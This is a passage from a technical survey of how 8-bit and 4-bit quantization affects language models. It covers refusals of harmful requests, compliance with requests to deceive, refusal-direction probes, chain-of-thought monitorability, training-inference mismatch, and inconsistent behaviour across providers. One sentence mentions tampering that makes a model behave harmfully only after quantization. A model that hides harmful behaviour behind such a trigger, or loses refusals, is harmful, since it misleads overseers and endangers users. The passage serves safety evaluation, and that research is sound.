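In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) rounded only the weights of two Qwen3 models. They used 300 questions per test for the 4B model. For the 1.7B model, they used 450 harmful requests and up to 1,000 questions on the other tests. "Complied" means that a judge model classified the response as fulfilling the request.

| Test | Model | BF16 | INT8 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
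| Complied with harmful requests | Qwen3-4B | 14.67% | 13.33% | 19.00% |
| Complied with harmful requests | Qwen3-1.7B | 56.67% | 59.78% | 77.56% |
| Complied with requests to deceive | Qwen3-4B | 42.67% | 47.00% | 53.67% |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Qwen3-4B | 51.47% | 50.77% | 51.86% |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 45.89% | 46.80% | 48.84% |
| Accuracy on BBQ (bias) | Qwen3-4B | 42.00% | 43.67% | 39.00% |
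| Accuracy on BBQ (bias) | Qwen3-1.7B | 50.40% | 49.50% | 47.80% |

After compression to INT8, Qwen3-4B complied with four fewer harmful requests than before, while Qwen3-1.7B complied with 14 more. Truthfulness and bias scores changed by less than 2 points, which is well within the variation expected by chance for tests of this size.

The largest INT8 change in the study is in compliance with requests to deceive, which rose by 13 requests out of 300. If 15 to 20% of responses flipped, a rise that large would happen by chance about 3 to 6% of the time on a single test, and more often on at least one test when more than a dozen are run. INT4 moved the score in the same direction by 11 points, which makes a small real effect at 8 bits more plausible, and a larger test could show whether there is one.

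The 1.7B model's jump to 77.56% at INT4 is partly a measurement problem, because the judge probably counted some broken text as compliance. Agnihotri and colleagues marked a response as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. The share of incoherent responses to harmful requests rose from 3.1% in BF16 to 3.8% in INT8, a difference of three responses, and to 42% in INT4.

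Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantized but Deceptive?* that models compressed to 2 to 4 bits still represented internally which statements were true, but readily gave false answers when the prompt was misleading. An ordinary truthfulness score could miss this weakness. The study did not include 8-bit models.

Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, tested five models with 7 to 8 billion weights, three of them adapted to medicine, using GPTQ to round only the weights. On three multiple-choice tests, the largest INT8 loss was 1.9% of the original score, or four questions out of 1,000. They also gave the models 450 harmful medical requests and reported no measurable loss of refusals in INT8. For example, Meditron-7B refused 46 requests in FP16 and 45 in INT8. At INT4, Qwen2.5-7B's refusals fell from 168 to 138, even though its multiple-choice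 scores barely changed.

The largest INT8 loss was on questions about medical emergencies, where Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 28.9% in FP16 to 26.2%, a relative fall of 9.4%. This subset has only 19 conversations, and the 95% confidence interval for the FP16 score runs from 9% to 49%. The models also graded their own answers, so rounding may have changed both Qwen2.5-7B's answers and its grading. Twagirayezu and Mitra call INT8 "universally safe" in their abstract, but the maximum loss of 1.9% they give there covers only the multiple-choice tests. The emergency result is too uncertain to show or rule out harm.

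According to Twagirayezu and Mitra, *Q-resafe* (2025) instead found weaker safety at both 4 and 8 bits, especially with methods that train the model further during quantization. Chhabra and Khalili left such methods out of their study because further training can have unintended effects on safety. Some of the loss may therefore come from the training rather than the rounding.

Most of these comparisons give only total scores, so readers can't see how many refusals each version lost and gained. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) is better in this respect. It releases every judge and human label for each prompt, so others can run paired tests, although the data cover 4-bit models.

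### Refusals with an 8-bit cache

Rounding the key-value cache can change refusals even if the weights stay in 16 bits. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. Their main measure is the share of a model's original refusals that turn into compliance:

conditional flip rate = refusals lost / refusals in 16 bits

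With an 8-bit integer cache, the rate ranged from 0% to 3.2% on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and from 0.5% to 10% on 320 requests from HarmBench. The formula leaves out requests that only the 8-bit version refused. The table adds these for all eleven models, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Test | Responses | Refusals, 16-bit | Refusals, 8-bit | Lost | Gained |
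|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 5,720 | 5,207 | 5,213 | 32 | 38 |
| HarmBench | 3,520 | 1,964 | 1,943 | 60 | 39 |

With an 8-bit cache, the models refused slightly more AdvBench requests, but their refusal rate on HarmBench fell by 0.6 percentage points. If the responses were independent, a drop that large would happen by chance about 2% of the time, but they aren't independent because all eleven models answered the same requests. The models refused only about 56% of HarmBench requests, so HarmBench probably has more requests near the boundary between refusing and complying, where small errors can change the outcome in either direction.

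Counting only lost refusals also makes one of the study's main examples look worse than it is. Xu and colleagues write that Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache while perplexity rose by only 3%. The model lost about 50 refusals on AdvBench but gained about 44, so its refusal rate fell from 63.1% to 61.9%. Yi-1.5-9B is a better example of a loss that perplexity would hardly reveal, because its refusal rate fell from 91.9% to 88.5% with a 4-bit cache while its perplexity also rose by 3%. The largest drops in refusals came with large increases in perplexity, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

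Xu and colleagues found a more serious 8-bit problem when they served Qwen2.5-7B with vLLM and an FP8 cache. Each setting received the same 100 requests.

| Cache format | Refused | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 99 | – |
| FP8 E4M3 | 93 | 7 |
| FP8 E5M2 | 69 | 30 |

With the E4M3 format, the model lost seven refusals and gained one. The exact McNemar test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.070 and a one-sided p-value, testing only for losses, of 0.035. The 95% confidence interval for the conditional flip rate is 3.5% to 13.9%. With an 8-bit integer cache that used a separate scale for each token, the same model had lost only one of 515 refusals. The E4M3 test ran on an RTX 3090, which cannot multiply in FP8, so the fault in how Hopper chips add cannot explain the loss.

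The large biases in Qwen2.5's keys probably explain much of the damage. Even the 8-bit integer cache raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity from 6.52 to 6.90, while no other model's rose by more than 0.01. The share of IFEval prompts on which Qwen2.5-7B followed every instruction also fell, from 69.5% to 59.9%. The damage therefore extended beyond safety, and a test of instruction-following would have revealed it.

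The small R1-Distill-Qwen reasoning models have the same kind of bias terms, so an FP8 KV cache could weaken their refusals too. The result is a poor guide to Qwen3 models, which lack these bias terms.

### Why internal probes miss the failures

Some researchers look for damage inside the model, which could be quicker than reading thousands of responses. A common starting point is the refusal direction. To find it, they average a layer's activations over harmful prompts, average them over harmless prompts, and subtract:

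r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

Chhabra and Khalili confirmed that this direction affects behaviour by adding it to the activations of compressed models, which made the models decline harmless requests. They then compared the directions before and after compression using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| Model | LLM.int8() | AWQ, 4-bit | Pruned versions |
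|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.337 to 0.539 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.732 to 0.902 |

They conclude that quantized models stay safer than pruned ones because they keep the original refusal mechanism. However, they compared how often the original and pruned models complied with harmful requests, and did not include the 8-bit models. Kadadekar's later results also show that keeping a similar direction is not enough to preserve refusals, since similarity stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ version, including those that lost more than half of their refusals.

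Cosine similarity ignores two changes that could affect refusals. Suppose a model refuses when its activation h for a prompt extends far enough in the refusal direction, so that h · r̂ exceeds a threshold, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. If rounding halves the length of r, the similarity is still 1, but the gap between harmful and harmless prompts is half as large. If rounding instead adds the same error δ to every activation, the subtraction removes it:

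(μ(harmful) + δ) − (μ(harmless) + δ) = r

The similarity is again 1, but h · r̂ has changed by δ · r̂ for every prompt. With a refusal threshold of 4, a shift of −1.5 would lower a signal of 5 to 3.5 and turn a refusal into compliance. Rounding can also disturb the later layers that turn the signal into words. Kadadekar says future work should test the size of the refusal direction.

Kadadekar also examined the 5% of neurons in each layer that reacted most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Quantization errors in these neurons were 1.39 times as large as in the others, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But the pattern appeared across AWQ and GPTQ versions in general, so it could not be used to tell the dangerous ones from the rest. The chosen neurons may also have larger weights, which would give them larger rounding errors whether or not they matter for safety.

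Two other measures, the model's uncertainty about its first token and the calibration of its confidence, did no better. All these tests used only 11 compressed versions, so a correlation had to be above about 0.6 to be significant, and a moderately useful probe could have failed to reach that threshold.

Prosvirnin and colleagues used a different probe. They estimated which words the model's internal state at the end of a prompt would make it likely to output later, and counted those related to danger or refusal. Their score, SafetyAUC, is the probability that a random harmful prompt has a higher count than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 means the counts do not separate the two groups. INT8 changed the score by at most 0.011 in any model, which fits the nearly unchanged behaviour.

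At INT4, Qwen3-1.7B's SafetyAUC probe score fell from 0.895 to 0.854, but its share of harmful responses also fell, from 20.4% to 18.8%. Two versions of Qwen3-4B, only one of which had extra safety training, had almost the same SafetyAUC in BF16 (0.976 and 0.973), but the grader marked 34.5% and 4.8% of their responses as harmful, respectively. The probe cannot replace testing a model's responses, because a model can recognize a dangerous request and still answer it.

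Measures based on the responses themselves worked better. Kadadekar's Refusal Template Stability Index combines changes in four features of a model's refusals: how common the usual opening is, how many different openings there are, how evenly they are used, and how long the refusals are. With a cutoff of 0.10, the index flagged all ten dangerous or nearly dangerous versions for a full safety test and classed 23 of the 45 compressed versions as low-risk. But Kadadekar used those same versions to set the weights and cutoff. The index also requires generating responses to harmful requests, and judging those responses directly takes little extra work.

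### Protecting refusals during quantization

Ordinary quantization methods try to keep a model's numbers or predictions close to the original on general text, which may contain few harmful requests. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, added a second aim. Their method adjusts the transformation applied before rounding so as to minimize

L = KL(safe model, quantized model) − α · KL(pre-trained model, quantized model)

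The pre-trained model is the model before instruction and safety training. Minimizing L keeps the quantized model close to the safe model and pushes it away from the pre-trained one. The first term covers the 500 tokens to which the safe model assigns the highest probability, and the second covers the 500 tokens on which the two reference models differ most. Wee and colleagues set α to 0.75.

The tests of the method covered only 4-bit weights and activations. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6% on SafetyBench in 16 bits, 57.5% with the best existing method and 60.1% with the new one. The gains for Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B were below 1 point. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, so a higher score does not prove that the model refuses harmful requests more often.

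Q-resafe instead repairs a model after quantization, and Wee and colleagues object that this requires extra selected data and further training. For the cache, Xu and colleagues use a diagnosis based on actual refusals. They round the cache of the layer where rounding does the most damage, once with a single scale for the whole tensor and once with one scale per channel, and calculate

1 − (flip rate with per-channel scales) / (flip rate with one scale)

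A value near 1 means that finer scales prevent most of the damage. For Qwen2.5-7B the value was 0.545, so the first two of its 28 layers were kept in 16 bits. This cut the conditional flip rate with a 4-bit cache from 90.3% to 1.9% and added 7% to the size of the cache.

With 8-bit weights, such methods have little measured loss to repair. An FP8 key-value cache on a model with extreme keys, such as Qwen2.5-7B, is the clearest case where protecting a few layers might help.

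Kadadekar also cites work showing that someone can tamper with a model so that harmful behaviour appears only after quantization.

### Reasoning models

Almost none of this evidence comes from models that were reasoning at length. The models in Kadadekar's study, the clinical study and the cache study are ordinary chat or base models. Xu and colleagues stopped each response at 256 tokens. The Qwen3 models can write a chain of thought, but Prosvirnin and colleagues turned that mode off. Agnihotri and colleagues judged whether responses complied, but not the reasoning that led to them.

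There appears to be no published comparison of refusal rates between 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model that reasons at length before deciding whether to refuse. The closest work is *ReasoningGuard* (2025), which adds short safety reminders while a model reasons. It reports that this defence worked about equally well under different quantization settings on R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, but it does not show how often the quantized models refuse without the defence.

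The chat results may not carry over to reasoning models. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. If a chat model is very likely to open with a refusal, 8-bit rounding has only a few chances to change the outcome. A reasoning model may discuss a request for hundreds of tokens before answering, and an 8-bit version will almost certainly write a different discussion. On mathematics problems, changes of this kind mostly cancelled out at 8 bits. They could cancel out for refusals too, but only if rounding does not consistently make arguments for complying more likely.

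Filling the cache with more text does not seem to cause harm by itself. Xu and colleagues placed 512 to 8,192 tokens of encyclopedia text before harmful requests, using a 4-bit cache, and flips did not increase steadily with length in either of the two models they tested. However, a model's own reasoning about a harmful request could influence its decision much more than unrelated text does.

A convincing test would need to be larger than most existing ones. If compression changes whether the model refuses on 10% of harmful requests, a test needs about 1,500 such requests, nearly three times as many as AdvBench contains, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-percentage-point fall in refusals. Repeated runs with random sampling would help, because the model may refuse a request in one run and accept it in another.

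The evidence is thinner still on whether the chain of thought stays informative. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer, and monitorable if reading it helps someone detect a particular property of the model's behaviour, such as an attempt to cheat. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) sets out a necessary condition for successful monitoring in terms of

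I(Z; O | X)

X is the prompt, Z the chain of thought and O the final answer or action. The expression measures how much information the chain of thought gives about the output beyond what the prompt gives. If it is zero, reading the reasoning cannot help predict what the model will do. A positive value doesn't guarantee that reading it will help, because the monitor may fail to understand the text.

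Accuracy scores don't show when a model reaches a correct answer through reasoning that skips essential steps, states conclusions without deriving them or merely restates the question. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls this "Hollow Convergence". The paper notes that chains of thought often fail to reflect a model's internal process even without quantization, and that earlier work had not established whether quantization makes this worse.

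No one seems to have published 8-bit measurements of faithfulness or monitorability either. Chains of thought stay the same length at 8 bits, which is mildly reassuring, but they could still reveal less about the answer. Researchers could test this by having the same monitor judge the 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model, with and without access to the reasoning, and comparing how much the reasoning helps the monitor with each version.

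## 8-bit models in service

Measuring how much 8-bit inference degrades a model requires a 16-bit original for comparison, and several of the largest open reasoning models don't have one. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 in FP8. Later models store most of their weights in 4 bits, some with 8-bit activations.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI rounded the expert weights of these two open models to the MXFP4 format during post-training, the stage after general pre-training that includes reinforcement learning. This differs from post-training quantization, which comes after all training. MXFP4 stores 32 four-bit floating-point numbers with one shared 8-bit scale, so each weight takes (32 × 4 + 8)/32 = 4.25 bits. The larger model has 117 billion weights and fits on a single 80 GB GPU, but would need about 234 GB in BF16.

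The Chinese company Moonshot AI chose 4-bit integers for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights. *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* explains that reasoning models write so much text that quantization often lowers their accuracy substantially. The company therefore used quantization-aware training on the experts, which roughly doubled generation speed. Published results support its concern more for 4-bit models than for 8-bit ones. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent tester, notes that Moonshot's earlier K2 models used FP8 and took up just over 1 TB, compared with about 594 GB for K2 Thinking.

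| Model | Format of most weights | When the rounding starts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | FP8 | Pre-training |
| gpt-oss-20b and 120b | MXFP4 | Post-training |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | INT4 | Post-training |
| DeepSeek-V4 | FP4 for experts, FP8 for most others | FP8 in pre-training, FP4 in post-training |
| Kimi K3 | MXFP4, with 8-bit activations | Supervised fine-tuning |

The last two models date from 2026. DeepSeek's download page lists V4 in FP8 and in a mixture of FP4 and FP8, but not in 16 bits. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion weights, which would take about 1.5 TB at 4.25 bits each and 5.6 TB in BF16. In a forum thread titled *BF16 when?*, users asked for a 16-bit version and others replied that none exists. Nvidia, however, still lists BF16 versions of its Nemotron 3.5 models.

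### Loss without a 16-bit original

A BF16 copy of K3 would take nearly four times the memory without recovering any lost precision. MXFP4 scales are powers of two, so BF16 can represent every scaled weight exactly and the copy would hold the same values.

Measuring any accuracy K3 lost by training this way would require a second training run without rounding, for comparison. Published benchmark scores don't measure this loss. Moonshot reports all of K2 Thinking's results in INT4, so they show how well the model that users download performs, but not how much accuracy it lost to rounding.

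The effect of a further conversion is easier to measure, but the baseline is then a 4-bit model. VESSL AI's *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, for example, stores the weights in 4 bits, with one scale per 128 weights, and uses FP8 activations. If it scored the same as Moonshot's 4-bit release, that would show the second conversion did no harm, but not whether the first one did.

Some conversions lose no information. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training software that keeps the expert weights in FP32, rounds them to FP4, and converts the result to FP8 for the multiplication. The nonzero FP4 magnitudes are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The FP8 format E4M3 can represent all of these multiplied by any power of two from 2⁻⁸ to 2⁶, so the FP4 scales within one FP8 block can differ by a factor of up to 16,384 without changing any weight. DeepSeek checked that its weights meet this condition. The experts therefore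 have the same values in FP4 and FP8, and storing them in FP4 saves memory without any further loss.

Developers can also measure the loss from rounding a single component. DeepSeek-V4's indexer scores the entries in the key-value cache to select which ones attention will read. Rounding these scores from FP32 to BF16 made the selection twice as fast and preserved 99.7% of the selected entries. A dropped entry has no influence on that attention step, whereas ordinary rounding would only have made it slightly inaccurate. DeepSeek made this change during quantization-aware training, so the model could adapt to it.

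### Training on answers generated at low precision

Reinforcement learning can use low precision even when the model being trained is 16-bit. The model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the tokens in successful answers more likely. Developers usually generate the answers with a fast inference program such as vLLM, sometimes with 8-bit weights or an 8-bit cache. A separate training program then recalculates the probability of every token, usually at higher precision, and updates the weights.

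The standard update assumes that the model being trained wrote the answers. If the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token, the answers come from a slightly different model. The usual correction relies on an identity from statistics:

average of f under p = average of (p/q) · f under q

Here q is the probability the inference program gives a token, p is the probability the training program gives it with the same weights, and f is the quantity the update averages. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls p/q for a single token the mismatch ratio. If the training program gives a token a 50% chance and the inference program gave it 40%, the ratio is 1.25, so the token counts 25% more in the average.

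Correcting each token separately is incomplete, because the text before the token also came from the inference program. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all earlier tokens, and this product becomes unstable over a long chain of thought. If the ratios typically differ from 1 by 1%, independently of each other, the product is typically off by about 25% over 500 tokens. It is typically off by a factor of 2.7 over 10,000 tokens, so a few answers can dominate the update.

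*FP8-RL* describes the common compromise of capping the largest ratios or leaving out the tokens or answers that have them. This makes the updates steadier but no longer exactly correct. For mixture-of-experts models, developers can also record which experts the inference program chose and use the same ones in training. Without such measures, the mismatch can make training unstable or cause the model's performance to collapse.

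Two programs can produce different results even if both use BF16. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) notes that one may round an intermediate result to 16 bits while the other keeps it in FP32. If a calculation produces 1.003 and then adds 0.003, rounding to BF16 after each step gives 1.0, while rounding only at the end gives 1.0078.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) proposes running both the training and inference programs in FP16, which rounds more finely than BF16 and so makes their results more likely to match. FP16 has a narrower range than BF16, but the paper argues that this matters less in fine-tuning than in pre-training. This is a simple remedy when both programs use 16 bits. It would do little for answers generated in FP8, because E4M3 rounds 128 times more coarsely than FP16 and the error from that rounding would remain.

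DeepSeek instead used the same rounding in training and inference. V4's training software calculates with weights that have been rounded to FP4, and the inference software generates answers with those FP4 weights. DeepSeek also wrote its kernels to give bit-identical results in training and inference, whatever else is in the batch. The model is therefore rewarded for answers generated in the format that users will run, unlike a model trained in BF16 and quantized afterwards.

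It is uncertain whether quantizing a model during training produces a better model than quantizing it afterwards. *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Webb and colleagues, NeurIPS workshop, 2025) reported that quantizing during reinforcement learning harmed learning. Models reasoned better with post-training quantization, or with QLoRA, which freezes the quantized weights and trains small additional matrices.

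One possible reason is that reinforcement learning changes weights in very small steps. If neighbouring 4-bit values are 0.1 apart and each update moves a weight by 0.0001, it can take hundreds of updates before the rounded weight changes. At 8 bits the gaps would be about 16 times smaller, so this problem should be milder. DeepSeek and Moonshot have shown that a model can reason very well after quantization-aware post-training, but their benchmark scores alone don't show that it reasons better than it would have if they had quantized it after post-training.

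### One model at many providers

Anyone with the hardware can sell access to an open model, and each provider chooses its own software, settings and number formats. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot says that K2's performance is inconsistent across providers and that users had no easy way to check it.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each provider and looks at the model's tool calls. One measure is the share of calls that follow the required format. The other is an F1 score, which compares the provider's decisions to call a tool with those of Moonshot's own service:

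F1 = 2 × (requests where both call a tool) / (provider's calls + Moonshot's calls)

The table shows selected results from 15 November 2025. K2-0905 is an earlier version of the model and does not use long reasoning. For providers whose results are above its cutoff, Moonshot publishes only the cutoff.

| Model | Service | Tool calls | Correct format | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 1,958 | 100% | about 76% between its own runs |
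| K2 Thinking | Fireworks | 1,703 | 100% | at least 73% |
| K2 Thinking | Together | 1,893 | 84.6% | at least 73% |
| K2 Thinking | NovitaAI | 1,778 | 96.5% | 72.2% |
| K2 Thinking | Chutes | 3,657 | 83.0% | 68.1% |
| K2-0905 | Moonshot | 1,274 | 100% | about 84% between its own runs |
| K2-0905 | Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| K2-0905 | Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

The largest differences are far too big to be due to chance. The F1 score for Chutes implies that its version called a tool on about 98% of the requests where Moonshot's did, but also on about 1,700 others. Nebius's version made half as many calls as Moonshot's. Neither pattern looks like the effect of 8-bit rounding, which in controlled tests shifts decisions in both directions.

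Small effects of numerical precision could easily go unnoticed. An F1 of 76% between two runs of Moonshot's own service means they disagree on about 940 of the 4,000 requests, or 23%. F1 is also a poor measure of small shifts in probability. If the official service calls a tool half the time on some request, a provider whose model does so 53% of the time will disagree with it in half of all paired runs, the same rate as between two runs of the official service.

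The format scores depend heavily on software. When Moonshot tested K2-0905 with open-source programs, 76% of the calls had the correct format with vLLM and 73% with SGLang. Four commercial providers scored between 72.0% and 72.9%, which suggests a shared cause. Moonshot recommends that providers use newer software versions and guided encoding, which blocks any token that would break the required format. With guided encoding, even a heavily quantized model could score 100%. Some of the test requests also contained wrongly named tool calls from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's own service corrected these names automatically, but other providers had to correct them themselves.

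vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes debugging K2's tool calls on that program. Its main advice is to use K2 models with updated chat templates. A chat template is the code that turns a conversation and a list of tools into the text that the model reads. A fault there changes the model's input, so it would affect a 16-bit model too.

Moonshot competes with the providers it tests and uses its own service as the standard. Its verifier shows that services under the same model name can behave differently, but it doesn't list each provider's number format, so the results can't be sorted into 8-bit and 16-bit services.

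Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a newer set of tests, including one suited to long reasoning. It runs each AIME 2025 problem 32 times, with up to 98,304 tokens per answer, to expose cache faults and quantization damage that shorter tests miss. Moonshot's service scored 98.4%, or about 15 failures in 960 attempts. A fall of 1.5 points would probably be detectable, but the model solves these problems so reliably that a modest loss of ability might not show. A low score could also come from the cache format, a fault in the cache software or the weights, and the test would not distinguish between these causes.

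Moonshot found that wrong sampling settings caused a significant share of the unusual scores users reported. Its service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode. No test in either set measures whether a provider's version still refuses harmful requests.

### Software faults that resemble quantization

The largest accuracy loss in the study by Kübler and colleagues occurred in a 4-bit model, but the 4-bit format probably didn't cause it. A version of Llama-3.3-70B with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations scored 17.70% in vLLM, 39 points below the original's 57.15%. The same format lowered the scores of an 8B Llama model by 1.7 points and a 24B Mistral model by 0.9.

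The researchers spot-checked the same 4-bit weights in another program, Hugging Face's Transformers, and found a much smaller loss. They concluded that vLLM had a bug. The McNemar test alone could not have shown this, because it detects that a model is worse but not why. Running the same file in two programs is a simple way to distinguish damaged weights from faulty software.

Commercial services can also get worse without any change to the weights. In August and early September 2025, users complained about the quality of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three overlapping faults. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. From 5 August, it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. After Anthropic changed how it distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August,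 as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reports. The second fault, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.

The third fault was a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude's software calculated token probabilities in BF16, but the TPU compiler converted some operations to FP32 to save time. Different steps could then identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes excluded from selection. In a simplified example, the highest probability is 0.4995, which BF16 rounds to 0.5. If the next step keeps only tokens with an FP32 probability of at least 0.5, it rejects the most likely token.

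Anthropic had worked around an early form of this problem in December 2024. When engineers removed the workaround in August 2025, they exposed another bug in a fast but approximate method of finding the most likely tokens, which returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes. Anthropic switched to an exact method and moved more of the calculation to FP32. Mixing 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic was enough to trigger this fault without any quantization, but users would have seen much the same symptoms as from a badly quantized model.

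Anthropic said its tests missed the decline partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Such faults are also hard to detect when they affect few requests. If a misrouted request were 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer, and 0.8% of requests were misrouted, average accuracy would fall by 0.16 points. At a flip rate of 10%, a test would need about 240,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. If 16% of requests were misrouted, about 600 questions would be enough, but only if the test ran on the live service during the fault.

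An average also obscures how unevenly users were affected. The routing tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server, so some users got a series of worse answers while most got none. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

### Stated precision and actual service

Developers of open models, such as OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot, often state the format, and so do some outside researchers. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) studied hidden computation in DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 while the models wrote filler tokens. It states in an appendix that it used 4-bit versions made by third parties because the originals would not fit in the available GPU memory. DeepSeek and Moonshot released these models in FP8, so the results may not fully apply to the versions that most people use.

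Readers can't tell from a statement about the released weights how a provider runs them. They also can't tell from a label such as "FP8" whether the cache and the attention calculation are in 8 bits, although these can affect accuracy more than the weights do. To identify a tested system, an evaluator would have to name the weights file, the formats of the activations and cache, the software version, the chip and the sampling settings.

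Users may not get a model's published performance even when its numerical values are identical. Moonshot warns that K2 Thinking may not reproduce its benchmark scores in the website's chat mode, which offers fewer tools and allows fewer tool calls. K3's answers can become unstable if an agent program doesn't pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it. Someone comparing either service with the published scores could mistake these effects for damage from quantization.

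Closed models are harder to check because users can't run the weights. Anthropic says in *Model output quality* (2025) that it never intentionally lowers quality because of demand. That would rule out switching to a cheaper, less accurate format at busy times, but Anthropic does not say which formats it normally uses. It also says it holds its Amazon, Nvidia and Google hardware to strict standards of equivalence, though the faults of 2025 meant it failed to meet them for several weeks.

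An outside tester can show that two services answer differently by sending both the same requests many times. This can't show whether the cause is the weights, the cache, a kernel, the chat template or the routing, because the tester can't change one of these while keeping the others fixed. If the model is open, the tester can run the released weights on rented hardware and change one setting at a time. Moonshot's full set of tests takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.
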